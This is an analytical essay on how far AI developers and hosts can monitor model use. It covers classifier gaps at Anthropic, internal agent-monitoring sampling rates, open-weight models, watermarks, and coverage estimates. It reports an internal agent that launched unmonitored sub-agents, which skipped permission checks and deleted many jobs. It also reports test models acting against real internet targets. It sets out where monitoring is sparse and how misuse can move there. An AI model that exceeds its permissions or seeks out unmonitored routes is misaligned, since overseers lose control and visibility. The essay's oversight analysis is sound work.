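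The other main protection is deciding who gets an exemption. The February edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists manual vetting of exempt users among the company's protections against chemical and biological weapons. Outsiders can't easily judge how strict the vetting is. Helton, in *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, writes that Anthropic's checks for its Cyber Verification Program were light and that, once verified, he could use Opus 4.7 to write ransomware. This is one user's account, and some security testers have legitimate reasons to write such code. But if the checks are light, records of verified users' activity matter more.

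Anthropic makes Claude Gov models for US national security agencies. When it announced them in June 2025, it said they refuse less when handling classified material. The February report includes separate alignment assessments for a Claude Gov model based on Sonnet 4.5 and for a version of Opus 4.6 with reduced refusals. Those assessments cover how the models behave, not whether anyone monitors what users ask. On a classified network, the agency would presumably have to do most of that monitoring itself.

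Outside testers also get models with fewer safeguards, and they may hold the only full record of what happened. In late July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, ran one cyber challenge 122 times on several models. According to ai.rud.is, the models acted against real targets on the internet in ten of those runs. Mythos 5, running without its normal safeguards, took 17 of the 19 actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, with its cyber classifiers off, took the other two. Anthropic hadn't yet reviewed the transcripts when it published its August Risk Report.

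Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* says the company has since asked every organisation that tests its pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of best practices. These commitments don't give Anthropic the records, but they may make another incident less likely.

### Eleven months without classifiers

The largest known gap in Anthropic's biology safeguards came from an unintended exemption. Anthropic uses outside vendors to supply people who talk to its models and judge the replies, and it trains on their feedback. In May 2025, it released its first models with classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons, but until April 2026 those classifiers didn't run on any traffic through its human-feedback platforms.

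About 50,000 people had access to the platforms during those eleven months, and they generated about 133 million exchanges, or roughly 2,700 each. The vast majority could hold open-ended conversations with the models, not just rate answers that Anthropic had prepared.

The vendors, rather than Anthropic, vetted these people. The Next Web quotes Anthropic's admission that many vendors' screening couldn't have stopped "even CB-1 threat actors", Anthropic's term for individuals or small groups with limited resources who want known chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic also acknowledged that before April 2026 such a person could probably have got a job with one of the vendors, for example in red-teaming, which involves deliberately trying to get harmful answers so that the developer can fix the problem.

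The cause was a setting attached to the traffic that Anthropic had intended only for internal use. It turned off both the blocking and the recording of anything the classifiers would have flagged. Nothing from the platforms reached Anthropic's reviewers.

These platforms would have produced no alerts whether or not anyone had misused the models. Anthropic could have detected the missing coverage from usage metadata, by comparing the number of exchanges on each surface with the number its classifiers had scored. It would have found millions of exchanges on these platforms, none of which had been scored.

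### What the review found

After discovering the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message people sent during the period for harmful biological content. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. The table below, based on The Next Web's account, shows where they came from and how many of them Anthropic's staff then read.

| Source of the flagged transcripts | Number | Read by staff |
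|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams | 757 | No number given |
| Deliberate red-teaming exercises | 378 | 30, chosen at random |
| Everyone else | 62 | All 62 |

The staff found no clearly concerning misuse, but a handful of conversations contained information that could serve both legitimate and harmful ends. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. It argues that an amateur would need sustained help over weeks to get much closer to a biological weapon.

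This is fairly good evidence that nobody openly asked for a weapon and got extended help, but it is weaker evidence about the red-teaming group. Red-teamers ask for dangerous information as part of their job, so a malicious one would have had a ready excuse, and Anthropic thought such a person could have been hired. Its staff read only about 8% of that group's 378 flagged transcripts. If 34 of those transcripts had been malicious, a random sample of 30 would have missed all of them about one time in 20.

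The short conversations are also only partly reassuring, because people averaged about 2,700 exchanges each and someone could have spread a project over many brief chats. The published accounts don't mention whether Anthropic grouped the transcripts by person before deciding which were high risk. If it didn't, the review would have had the same weakness that live screening has with Houze's two questions.

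A smaller incident on the same platforms suggests that some contractors were willing to break the rules. A few people at data-labelling vendors exploited a flaw to get an API key and used models outside their assigned work. This access stayed open for several weeks and for about two of them included Mythos Preview, then among Anthropic's most capable models, without biology classifiers to block requests. Anthropic's own monitoring didn't flag the incident. The company learned of it from an outside tip in April 2026 and contained it within 90 minutes. According to the blogger thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic checked the logs and judged the risk to be low.

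### A surface missing from the risk assessment

Anthropic published its February 2026 report while the classifiers were still off. It said the report assessed its activities as a whole, including models it ran only internally. It rated the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible", and counted both the real-time classifiers and the manual vetting of exempt users as protections.

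But Anthropic admitted in August that it hadn't considered the human-feedback platforms as a source of risk. Tens of thousands of people were using its models without the first protection and had never gone through the second. Anthropic now rates the February risk as "low" instead of "very low". It also thinks the discovery makes it more likely that there are "other, similar issues unknown to us".

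Testing the classifiers more thoroughly wouldn't have revealed the problem. In October 2026, Anthropic reported that its automated red-teaming system had matched or beaten the best human attempts against its biology classifiers in all 24 comparisons. Such tests measure how easily someone can fool a classifier that is running, not which traffic it runs on. Finding that out requires a complete list of surfaces and a check that each one sends its traffic to the classifier. The blogger thezvi similarly thought that if someone claimed to have got around Anthropic's classifiers, there was a good chance they had found a route where the classifiers weren't running.

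### When there are transcripts to review, and when there aren't

Anthropic could review the contractors' traffic only because it still had the transcripts, which it probably kept as training material. Under the standard API's 30-day rule, Anthropic would have deleted most of the text by April, and without classifier flags, it would have had no reason to keep any of it longer. Under zero data retention, it would have had no transcripts to review.

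In another incident in the August report, an employee whose AI use Anthropic didn't log gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions caused the agent to start other agents that skipped permission checks and were also unmonitored. One of them deleted a large number of jobs, which is how Anthropic learned of the incident. Anthropic believes the agent was trying to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this.

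Even the internal use that Anthropic did monitor was monitored unevenly. The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes in an appendix how the company monitors its own use of its models. The table below gives the shares of this use that its software checked after the fact, as ai.rud.is lists them. The last column gives the calculated chance that the software would check at least one step if an agent did something harmful in ten steps, assuming that it picked steps independently.

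| Internal traffic | Share checked | Chance of checking at least one of ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| Replies with extended reasoning, from common agent software | 100% | 100% |
| Other replies with extended reasoning and signs of tool use | 5% | 40% |
| Potentially consequential tool use, from common coding agents | 25% | 94% |
| Other API traffic with signs of tool use | 0.2% | 2% |
| Everything else | 0.02%, not consistently | 0.2% at most |

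Checking 0.2% of the traffic could work well for catching repeated behavior. If an agent did something harmful in 1,000 separate steps, the software would have about an 86% chance of checking at least one of them. It would probably miss a single short incident like the deleted jobs, even if Anthropic had been logging that employee's traffic.

Monitoring can also miss the harm in a step it has checked. A second stage of software removes false alarms, and researchers then read about 50 cases a week. According to thezvi, this stage cuts false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two cases it also threw out most of the real problems. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking the system in February and March and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has fixed.

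The sampling figures describe the system as of the August report. On 31 August, Anthropic said it had extended this monitoring to most other internal use of its most capable models as agents, and was building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections. By 1 January 2027, it aims to have central records of all its critical AI development work and to have AI search them for security threats and for worrying behaviour by staff or the models.

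## Open-weight models run by others

Suppose the bank stops buying access to Claude and downloads an open-weight model to run on its own servers. When an employee asks a question, those servers compute the whole reply without needing an internet connection, so the model's developer receives neither the question nor any sign that someone asked one.

The software around the model might go online, for example to search the web or report a crash, but the bank chooses that software and can block its connections. Some developers, including Alibaba, IBM and NVIDIA, have published safety classifiers alongside their models. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) that anyone who runs the model can trivially disable them. The classifiers can still prevent accidents and deter unskilled attackers, according to *Frontier Open-Weight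 AI Risk Management Framework*.

Even if a developer learns of a problem some other way, it can't fix the copies people already have. In April 2025, OpenAI reversed an update to GPT-4o after outside evaluators found that the model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI couldn't do the same with gpt-oss-120b, its open-weight model, which had over 3 million downloads a month from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing such models.

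### One model in three places

Many people use open-weight models without downloading them. The table below shows who could monitor a request to the same model in three places.

| Where the model runs | Who receives the text | Who could monitor it |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own app or API | The developer | The developer |
| A commercial host | The host, and any router in between | The host or router; the developer only if one of them shares the data |
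| Private hardware | The person or organisation running the copy | Only that person or organisation |

When a developer serves its own open-weight model through an API, publishing the weights makes no difference to monitoring that use. Z.AI, a Chinese developer, offers its GLM models through an API as well as for download, and it can screen and store API requests just as Anthropic can for Claude.

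Commercial hosts can also choose to monitor use. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, studied AI Ping, a router for open-weight models. In late 2025, AI Ping listed 29 hosts, of which 23 offered DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models. Hosts can add their own safety layers, so two hosts may screen use of the same model differently. A host may also treat open-weight models differently from other models, as AWS does on Bedrock.

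Some hosts let people publish small applications built on a model. For *Your Space is My Zone*, Gu, Pu and colleagues (2026) collected 972,546 public applications from Hugging Face, Replicate and ModelScope, and found that the applications' logs can contain users' prompts. A platform could therefore analyse at least some of these prompts. But users can also download an application and run it themselves, in which case the platform receives nothing.

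Only a copy on private hardware is hidden from every outside party. If an employee puts both of Houze's questions to the bank's copy, only the bank can log and connect them. If the bank rents a cloud server, the cloud company knows about the rental and how heavily the server is used, though it wouldn't ordinarily see the questions.

A model's size limits who can run it on their own hardware. Kimi K2, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI, has about a trillion parameters, far too many for an ordinary laptop. Most people who want to use a model that large probably have to rely on a hosting service.

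### The case for private copies

A private copy gives the bank stronger protection than zero data retention (ZDR), because no outside company processes the text even briefly. Private copies also work where the internet is unreliable or data has to stay on the premises. Security teams can use them to look for vulnerabilities or respond to a break-in without depending on a few AI companies.

Researchers also benefit, because some studies of how a model arrives at its answers need direct access to the parameters, which an API doesn't provide. Casper and colleagues note that the release of DeepSeek-R1 allowed independent safety research on a model close to the frontier. Testers with a private copy could also keep their secret questions on their own machines, which would avoid the problem that stopped ARC Prize from testing Fable 5.

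How much researchers can learn about an open-weight model depends on what its developer releases besides the weights. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) found that models with publicly available training data accounted for 79.3% of Hugging Face downloads up to 2022 but about 39% in 2025. Without that data, a researcher may be able to find a harmful behaviour but not where the model learned it.

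These benefits may outweigh the loss of monitoring for many models. If a model only gives attackers help they could already get elsewhere, an unmonitored copy adds little risk. Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, makes this argument in the framework it wrote with Z.AI, which has a commercial interest in open release. Casper and colleagues also want a mix of open and proprietary models, though they think it is unclear how much risk open release adds.

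### What a download count measures

Hugging Face logs give the fullest public picture of who publishes open-weight models and which ones people download. Longpre and colleagues, some of whom work for Hugging Face, used its internal records to build a weekly history of downloads from June 2020 to August 2025. They counted at most one download per user per day, to reduce repeats by automated systems, and dropped models with fewer than 200 downloads. The remaining 851,000 of the site's 1.88 million models accounted for 97.6% of all downloads, or about 2.2 billion.

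People sent more messages than that to ChatGPT every day in June 2025. Each message is one use of a model, but a downloaded copy might answer millions of questions or none. The invented cases below show how much the number of downloads and the number of uses can differ over a year.

| Case | Downloads counted | Questions answered |
|---|---|---|
| The bank downloads a model once; 10,000 employees each ask 20 questions a day on 250 working days | 1 | 50 million |
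| 1,000 students each download it and never open it | 1,000 | 0 |
| A software company's test system downloads it every day to check that it loads | Up to 365 | 0 |

The third case is a known problem. vLLM, a program for running models, automatically downloads a small model called OPT-125M when its developers test their code, although hardly anyone uses that model for anything else. Longpre and colleagues therefore based many of their results only on downloads of models less than a year old, reasoning that people move to better versions within a year. This cutoff probably excludes some real use too. Li and colleagues found that older models still received traffic after their successors came out, and a bank that has thoroughly tested one version has good reason to keep it.

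The history also leaves out models that were no longer public when the researchers collected their data. If Hugging Face had removed a model for breaking its rules, that model's downloads would be missing, though they might matter most to someone studying misuse. Copies downloaded from other sites or passed between people are missing too.

Many of the downloads have little to do with chatbots. Longpre and colleagues paid trained annotators to record what each of the most popular models does. Text generators accounted for about 20% of downloads in 2025, and many of the others were models that generate images or sort and search text. Half the downloads that year were of models with at most 406 million parameters, about 1/2,500 the size of Kimi K2.

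Developers can learn a little more by requiring people to share information about themselves before downloading a model. In 2025, models with this requirement accounted for only 1.2% of downloads. The information covers only the person who first downloads a copy, so developers still don't learn who uses it or what they ask.

### Counting derived models

Another way to gauge a model's spread is to count the versions other people make from it. Someone might fine-tune a model for medical questions, or quantize it, which means storing its parameters less precisely so it needs less memory. If they upload the result, its page may name the original model.

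These counts can show what people want to change. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of text models to disable their safeguards. One skilled person can do this and share the result, so others can get a model that rarely refuses without knowing how to modify one.

The number of versions is a poor measure of how much people use them. One person can add ten versions by uploading a model in ten quantized formats, and the count misses any model that a criminal group fine-tunes privately. Hugging Face's records also often omit a model's parent. Annotators hired by Longpre and colleagues filled in this information for only 2,875 models, though those models accounted for almost half of all downloads.

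Downloads can be hard to attribute to a developer. A group called lmstudio-community, which repackages other developers' models in more convenient formats, accounted for 16.4% of downloads of models created in the year to August 2025. DeepSeek's own pages accounted for 9.6%. Some of the repackaged models were presumably DeepSeek's, so counting only its own pages would understate its reach. For some of their results, Longpre and colleagues instead credited downloads to the original model's developer.

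### Requests at hosts and routers

Hosts and routers can count requests, which are much closer to actual use. Gu and colleagues report that Meta's Llama applications on Replicate have processed over 600 million requests. That figure covers one family of models on one platform, but it shows how much use a few hosted copies can support.

Li and colleagues analysed more detailed records from AI Ping for the last three months of 2025. For each request, the service could log the model, the host, the time and the number of tokens, and some requests also had task-type labels. DeepSeek-V3 and R1 together received 32% of the requests to the models in the published comparison, and the top five entries received 87.4%.

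To protect its customers, AI Ping published most volumes only relative to one another, so outsiders can't calculate total usage. One cost comparison gives some sense of scale, as it covered about 1.5 million requests to a single model, Qwen3-32B, with more than a billion input tokens.

AI Ping's users aren't typical of users worldwide. About 89% of its requests appeared to come from within China. Other routers have different biases. Longpre and colleagues considered OpenRouter's figures but rejected them because its users and selection of models were limited and its traffic leaned towards models without an API elsewhere. No router records requests sent directly to a host or to a private copy of a model.

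The model name in these records can also be wrong, as it can with resellers, because a host might quantize or fine-tune a model without changing the name it advertises. Li and colleagues didn't claim to have verified which weights each host ran. Such small differences probably don't affect most of their results, but anyone tracing a harmful answer to a particular version would need to check which weights the host ran.

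Counting hosts instead of requests doesn't work well either. A fair number of hosts listed QwQ-32B, for example, but it received little traffic. (The researchers work for the company behind AI Ping, which has an interest in showing that routing is useful, though that matters less for these counts than for its claims about cost savings.)

### Scanning for exposed servers

Internet scans look for private copies directly. Many programs for running models can accept requests over a network, and an owner who forgets to set up a password or firewall may leave one open to the whole internet. A scanner sends a harmless request, such as a request for the list of installed models, to large numbers of internet addresses and records the ones that reply the way these programs do.

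Such a scan can show which models are installed on exposed servers, and repeating it can show whether those servers stay online. But it mostly finds servers that their owners exposed by mistake. It would normally miss the bank's copy, which would be behind a firewall, and a model on someone's laptop, which would accept requests only from that laptop. It could also count a server twice if its address changed, or include decoys that security researchers set up to attract attackers.

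Suppose a scan finds 10,000 genuine servers. There are a million private servers if 1% of them are exposed, but only 50,000 if 20% are. The scan alone doesn't show which percentage is right. It also doesn't show whether a server answers thousands of questions a day or has been forgotten by its owner, since both kinds may reply to the scanner in the same way.

### Watermarks and fingerprints

Watermarks and fingerprints can sometimes help an investigator work out which model wrote a phishing email, or whether a company is secretly using a model in breach of its licence, but they don't measure how often anyone uses a model.

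One kind of watermark is a pattern in the model's output that a detector can later recognise. The software running the model creates the pattern by slightly favouring some words over others as the model writes. A user who runs an open-weight model controls that software and can switch the watermark off.

Developers can make a mark harder to remove by putting it in the weights. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model trained to state its name and version when someone asks, "Who are you?" A subtler version might respond in an unusual way to a secret phrase. Developers can also add a faint pattern to the parameters. An investigator has to be able to question the model to check for a trained response, and needs its files to check for a pattern in the parameters. Without the bank's cooperation, they could do neither with its private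 copy.

If investigators find one model's watermark in 500 phishing emails, they have evidence that the model wrote them. But they don't know who ran it, because every copy from the same public download would normally carry the same watermark. They also don't know how many other emails the model wrote or how many harmless questions it answered. Some matches may also be false. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of ordinary emails, checking a million of them will produce about 10,000 false matches.

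Watermarks for tracing a model's output can also disappear when people make routine changes to the model. Casper and colleagues cite tests in which watermarks became undetectable after quantization, fine-tuning, merging with another model or removing some of the parameters. Quantized models accounted for about 12% of 2025 downloads among the popular models that Longpre and colleagues examined, so a watermark could disappear even when nobody meant to hide anything.

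If a model has no watermark, researchers can compare its parameters with another model's to test whether one came from the other. Comparing one pair takes little compute, but tracing the origins of every model on Hugging Face with current methods would take millions of comparisons, and people may upload thousands of new models a day. Researchers also can't compare versions that nobody uploads.

Better tracing could also reduce the privacy that makes private copies attractive. Bengio and colleagues warn that overly broad tracking could lead to surveillance of legitimate research and users.

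### What remains unsolved

Nobody has yet shown how to make watermarks that reliably survive the changes people commonly make to models, especially several changes in a row. Researchers also have no standard test for comparing how well different watermarks survive. They haven't solved how to trace a model's origins when it derives from several others, was trained on the outputs of a model with a different design, or was made by someone trying to hide where it came from.

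A related idea is for developers to prove how they trained a model, for example that they left out a certain kind of dangerous data. Such a proof currently requires too much computation for large models. Even if it became practical, it would not show how people use the model.

Casper and colleagues also checked what developers reported about their safety methods for ten of the most downloaded language and multimodal model families released in 2025, and for several image and video models commonly used to make deepfakes. None of the technical reports mentioned methods for tracing the model or releasing it in stages, though the developers may have used such methods without reporting them.

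Releasing a model in stages gives the developer some time to monitor its use. In August 2026, Z.AI first let approved security partners evaluate GLM-5.3, then widened access and offered an API, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. While people use a model through the API, the developer can see what they ask and improve its safeguards. But an attacker can wait for the weights, so an absence of misuse during this period isn't strong evidence that the model won't be misused later.

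*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* suggests that, after releasing a model, developers look for misuse of similar proprietary models and monitor altered versions that people share publicly. If Anthropic catches criminals using Claude to steal passwords, Z.AI can reasonably suspect that others are trying the same thing with downloaded copies of GLM. This approach can help identify types of misuse but not measure how common they are, and it may miss types that people try only on private copies because they know Anthropic monitors Claude.

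Under the framework, the sites that distribute models and the companies that run them are the main remaining places for identity checks and monitoring. Both have limits. Hugging Face can remove a model that breaks its rules, but it can struggle to find such models among so many, and copies already downloaded will keep working. A host can block a customer, but the customer may be able to use the same model through a competitor. On AI Ping, someone blocked by one host of DeepSeek-V3 would have had 22 others to try.

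Hosts could still monitor much of the use of the largest open-weight models, because few people have the hardware to run them. The framework predicts that misuse of these models will be concentrated among well-resourced groups for the same reason. But these groups are the most able to buy their own hardware and avoid hosts.

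## Estimating the share of use that is monitored

No developer appears to have published the share of its models' use that it monitors, either overall or for any one kind of monitoring. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores AI companies on what they disclose, has separate indicators for how much people use a model and how its developer monitors it after release. An estimate of coverage needs both, because it combines the size of each surface with the share of it that is monitored. A developer could work out most of this from its own records. An outsider has to assume many of the numbers, but can still see which ones affect the estimate most.

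### Units of use

Coverage can be measured as a share of accounts, requests, tokens or spending, and the choice can greatly change the result. The table below uses invented figures for one day at a host that keeps chats from its consumer app and also serves a bank's coding agent under zero data retention (ZDR).

| Unit | Consumer app (text kept) | Bank (ZDR) | Share with text kept |
|---|---|---|---|
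| Accounts | 300 | 1 | 99.7% |
| Requests | 900 | 100 | 90% |
| Spending | $20 | $50 | 29% |
| Tokens | 0.9 million | 5 million | 15% |

The consumers send many short messages and mostly use the free version. The bank's agent sends long files of code with each request, so its one account uses more tokens than 300 consumers combined.

Tokens are probably the best general unit for measuring use, because hosts count them for billing even when they discard the text. Anthropic's *Usage and Cost API* gives customers token counts by model, workspace and API key, usually within five minutes of a request, without any prompts or replies. Anthropic also sets retention by workspace, so it could calculate the share of API tokens that comes from workspaces with ZDR without reading any text. OpenAI lets approved customers choose ZDR for each project, so it could presumably do the same.

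Token counts overstate some kinds of use. An agent that takes 50 steps may resend its instructions and history at every step, so the same sentence can count 50 times. Anthropic's figures separate cached input from new input and output, so an analyst could leave out much of the repetition.

The figures available to customers also have gaps. For an organisation on Claude Enterprise, Anthropic's usage report leaves out text chats, Claude Code in the terminal and Cowork, an agent for office tasks. The cost report includes charges for those products, but not use covered by an employee's seat fee. Anthropic warns that the two reports can't be reconciled. Anthropic presumably has fuller records, but a customer that calculated its own coverage from these reports could miss much of what its employees do.

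Outsiders can observe spending more easily than tokens, but spending changes with prices. *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*, a post by the corporate card company Ramp, which tracks what its business customers pay for AI, put the effective price of a million tokens at $0.68, down 41% from $1.15 in March 2026. If a host earns half its revenue from a monitored service and half from an unmonitored one, halving the price of the monitored service lowers coverage measured by spending from 50% to 33%, even if use of both stays the same.

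Counting accounts or whole campaigns makes more sense for some kinds of misuse. A dangerous question about a pathogen may take 50 tokens, while the distillation campaigns that Anthropic reported took 16 million exchanges.

### A worked example

Coverage at a given level of monitoring is

C = Σ w·m

where w is a surface's share of all use, m is the fraction of that surface's use that the monitoring reaches, and Σ means adding up the results for every surface. The shares have to be in the same unit and add up to 100%. The table below applies the formula to retained-data monitoring, again with invented figures.

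| Surface | Share of use (w) | Fraction retained (m) | Contribution to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer apps | 40% | 1 | 40% |
| Standard API | 25% | 1 | 25% |
| API with ZDR | 15% | 0 | 0% |
| Third-party clouds | 20% | 0.3 | 6% |
| Total | 100% | | 71% |

If classifiers screen every request on all four surfaces, live screening covers 100% of the same company's requests that day. This includes all of the ZDR traffic, none of which counts towards the 71%.

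People also run open-weight models on private hardware, where no outside company can monitor them. If their use equals half the hosted total, there are 150 units of use in all for every 100 hosted units. Of those 150 units, 71 are retained, so retained coverage falls to 47%. Live-screening coverage falls to 67%.

Whether to include the private copies depends on what the estimate is for. A developer describing its own service can reasonably leave out copies of other companies' models. A government that wants to know how much of its country's AI use anyone could monitor should count them, but it would have to guess their share, since downloads and exposed servers are poor measures of use. Ramp found that 6.4% of its AI-buying customers paid for platforms that serve open-weight models, but this is a share of firms, not of requests. Those platforms also sell access to closed models and can monitor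 use themselves.

An error in m changes C in proportion to the size of the surface, so the formula shows which missing facts matter most. C would be 65% if clouds retained nothing and 85% if they retained everything. If every ZDR customer in the example moved to OpenAI's PSP or Anthropic's EFS, and software could then read all their stored text, C would rise from 71% to 86%.

The 71% applies to single requests, but hosts keep text mainly to connect several requests. Suppose the person in Houze's example sends each question through a surface picked at random, with larger surfaces more likely to be picked. The chance that hosts store both questions is 0.71 × 0.71, or about 50%. For a plan in three parts, it is 36%. The chance doesn't fall this way for someone who sends everything through one account, since the host normally keeps either all of it or none.

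### Deciding what counts as monitored

Setting m to zero for ZDR ignores the text that Anthropic keeps under its exceptions. For example, Anthropic's *API and data retention* lists a retention period of 29 days for batch jobs, which customers submit in bulk and collect later, and up to 30 days for data from the code-execution tool. If the bank sent half its tokens as batch jobs, its m would be about 0.5.

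It's also not completely clear whether Anthropic keeps text from its standard API. The same Anthropic page says that conversation content "is not retained by default" and names Covered Models as the exception. But Anthropic's commercial policy is to delete API text within 30 days, and the page also calls 30-day retention "standard". Anthropic probably does keep the text, since customers would otherwise have little reason to negotiate ZDR. If it doesn't, standard API use of Opus and Sonnet would count as zero, and the 71% in the example could fall as low as 46%.

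Clouds need at least two rows because Anthropic processes the data on some services and the cloud company does on others. Suppose clouds account for 20% of total use. Anthropic keeps the text for 6 of those 20 percentage points, the cloud companies keep it for another 8, and nobody keeps it for the last 6. Anthropic's coverage of total use is then 71%, and coverage by Anthropic and the cloud companies together is 79%.

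A host may also store text that its software never analyses. If the software in the example analysed a random tenth of the stored conversations, it would cover 7.1% of all use. The host could still review the rest after an alert, so the share stored and the share analysed are both worth reporting.

### How far a rule for one model reaches

The shares in the example are invented, but spending data give some idea of how much traffic Anthropic's June 2026 retention rule for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 could affect. On his blog, Willison (2026) relayed Ramp's breakdown of its customers' July spending on Anthropic's models. Fable 5 accounted for 8.0% of that spending, while Opus 4.8, which the rule didn't cover, accounted for 28.0%.

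Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis* puts Fable at 11.4% of spending and 6% of tokens for about the same period. Neither page explains why these figures differ from those in Willison's list. The ten models in that list add up to only 63% of spending, so the rest may be spending that Ramp couldn't match to a model. If so, Fable made up 12.7% of the spending that Ramp could match, which is fairly close to 11.4%.

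The rule probably increased coverage by less than any of these shares, because it could add coverage only where Anthropic wasn't already keeping the text, which is 29% of use in the worked example. If Fable accounted for 6% of tokens on every surface, retaining all of its traffic would add 0.29 × 0.06, or 1.7 percentage points, raising total coverage from 71% to just under 73%.

Even that may be too high, because customers with ZDR had the most reason to avoid Fable. In Claude Code, Anthropic doesn't make Fable the default for organisations with ZDR, and choosing the "best" model gives them Opus. The September exemption then let eligible customers use Fable without retention.

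A rule for a more popular model would have covered more use. GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's flagship in July, made up 25% of the OpenAI tokens that Ramp's customers bought, about four times Fable's share of their Anthropic tokens. Ramp attributes Fable's slow start to its price, roughly twice Sol's. However, if most serious attackers wanted Fable, the extra 1.7 points of coverage could include a large share of the dangerous use.

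Ramp's sample leaves out most of the AI use a developer would need to count. Its main index covers more than 85,000 American businesses but misses free tools and employees' personal accounts. The token figures come from a smaller group that uses one Ramp product to track AI costs. Ramp says this group isn't representative of its customers' total AI spending. The group leans towards technology firms, so Ramp thinks Fable's true share was probably lower still.

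Vantage's *Model index*, which tracks spending by another company's customers, gave a much higher share. Fable 5 took 28.4% of spending on all developers' models in the first half of August, with 3,224 users, while Opus 5 took 31.6% with 10,570 users. The average Fable 5 user therefore spent about three times as much as the average Opus 5 user, so counting users instead of spending would make Fable 5's share look much smaller.

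These shares can also change within weeks. Between the weeks ending 25 September and 23 October, Anthropic's share of token spending in Ramp's sample rose from 51.3% to 60.5%, while its share of tokens rose only from 56.1% to 59.8%. An estimate of coverage should therefore use retention rules and usage shares from the same period.

### Putting bounds on misuse

Suppose a host establishes that 0.1% of requests in the covered 71% are misuse. The overall rate is

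C·r + (1 − C)·u

where r is the rate in covered traffic and u is the rate in the rest. The host knows r but not u. If none of the uncovered requests are misuse, the overall rate is 0.71 × 0.1%, or 0.071%. If all of them are, it is 29.071%. Nobody would believe the second figure, but the covered traffic can't rule it out, because it contains no information about the rest.

A narrower range requires an assumption about u. If the uncovered rate is at most ten times the covered rate, it can't exceed 1%. The uncovered 29% then adds at most 0.29 percentage points, so the overall rate is at most 0.361%. The table below shows how this upper limit changes with the multiple.

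| Uncovered rate compared with covered rate | Overall misuse rate | Share of misuse in covered traffic |
|---|---|---|
| One-tenth | 0.074% | 96% |
| The same | 0.1% | 71% |
| Ten times | 0.361% | 20% |
| A hundred times | 2.971% | 2% |

In every row, the host covers 71% of use, but it covers 71% of misuse only if misuse is equally common in covered and uncovered use. If misuse is ten times as common where the host has no stored text, four-fifths of all misuse happens there.

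The calculation also treats 0.1% as the true rate in covered traffic, but a real host would know only about the misuse it caught. If its monitoring caught half the cases and those made up 0.1% of requests, the true rate would be 0.2%, and the ceiling under the ten-times assumption would double to 0.722%. Outsiders can't make this correction because they don't know what share of misuse the monitors catch. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* (2025), a test of specialised systems for catching harmful prompts, notes that there are no public evaluations of the monitors that companies like Anthropic run in-house.

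A host can get some evidence about the uncovered rate without storing much text. Anthropic keeps classifier results under ZDR, so it could compare its classifiers' flag rates for ZDR and standard API traffic. If the rates are similar, a hundredfold difference in openly harmful requests is hard to believe. The comparison wouldn't provide evidence about plans like the one in Houze's example.

Some ZDR customers might also agree to let reviewers read a random sample of their requests. If 300 independent requests contain no misuse, the host can be about 95% confident that the misuse rate among those customers is below 1%, the highest rate the ten-times assumption allows. To be equally confident that the rate is below 0.1%, it would need about 3,000 requests with no misuse. But customers who volunteer are probably more careful than average.

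### Why misuse may concentrate where monitoring is weak

The simplest reason to expect a higher rate of misuse in uncovered traffic is that some attackers choose it. Someone who knows that Anthropic keeps and analyses API requests may prefer a downloaded model that no company can monitor. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) argues that this is becoming more practical because a weaker model can make up for some of its limits by doing more computation for each answer. In one example, a small open-weight Qwen model matched larger reasoning models, including a version of OpenAI's o3-mini, after researchers had it repeatedly combine its own attempts. These benchmark results show that attackers have an alternative, but not how many use it.

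Enforcement can have the same effect on people who planned nothing in advance. A host bans users it catches, so over time the persistent ones move to surfaces where nobody catches them. Suppose 1,000 of a million requests on a monitored surface are misuse, and after a crackdown the people behind 600 of them switch to private copies and carry on as before. The misuse rate on the monitored surface falls from 0.1% to 0.04%, which the host could report as a success, but the total amount of misuse hasn't changed.

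Stolen credentials may also move misuse to where monitoring is weaker, even if the thief doesn't intend it. Enterprises are the customers most likely to have zero data retention (ZDR). If someone steals an API key from a bank with ZDR, the bank's privacy terms also cover the thief's use.

Misuse may be less common on some uncovered surfaces, though. Companies approve customers for ZDR, and an approved hospital is probably a safer customer than someone who has just opened an API account. A criminal looking for something free and easy may just use a consumer app. Some skilled attackers also accept the risk of being caught in order to use the best available tools. Goemans and colleagues mention a Chinese state-sponsored group that built a complex system around Claude Code in autumn 2025, even though Anthropic could monitor it.

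Cases like that can't show how much misuse moves elsewhere, because a developer mostly learns about the attackers who stay on its services. A group that did the same work with an open-weight model on its own servers wouldn't appear in any developer's threat report. The multiple in the table probably also varies by surface. It could well be below one for approved ZDR customers and above one for private open-weight copies, so a single multiple for all uncovered use is only a rough guide.

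### Checking the estimate

A host can test its monitoring with seeded accounts, which its staff or a contractor set up to imitate attackers. It should first check whether the monitoring runs at all. If Anthropic had sent one forbidden biology question through its human-feedback platforms each week, it could have noticed within days, instead of after eleven months, that nothing was being blocked or recorded. To catch that kind of failure, a host needs to run these tests on every surface, including those it assumes are safe.

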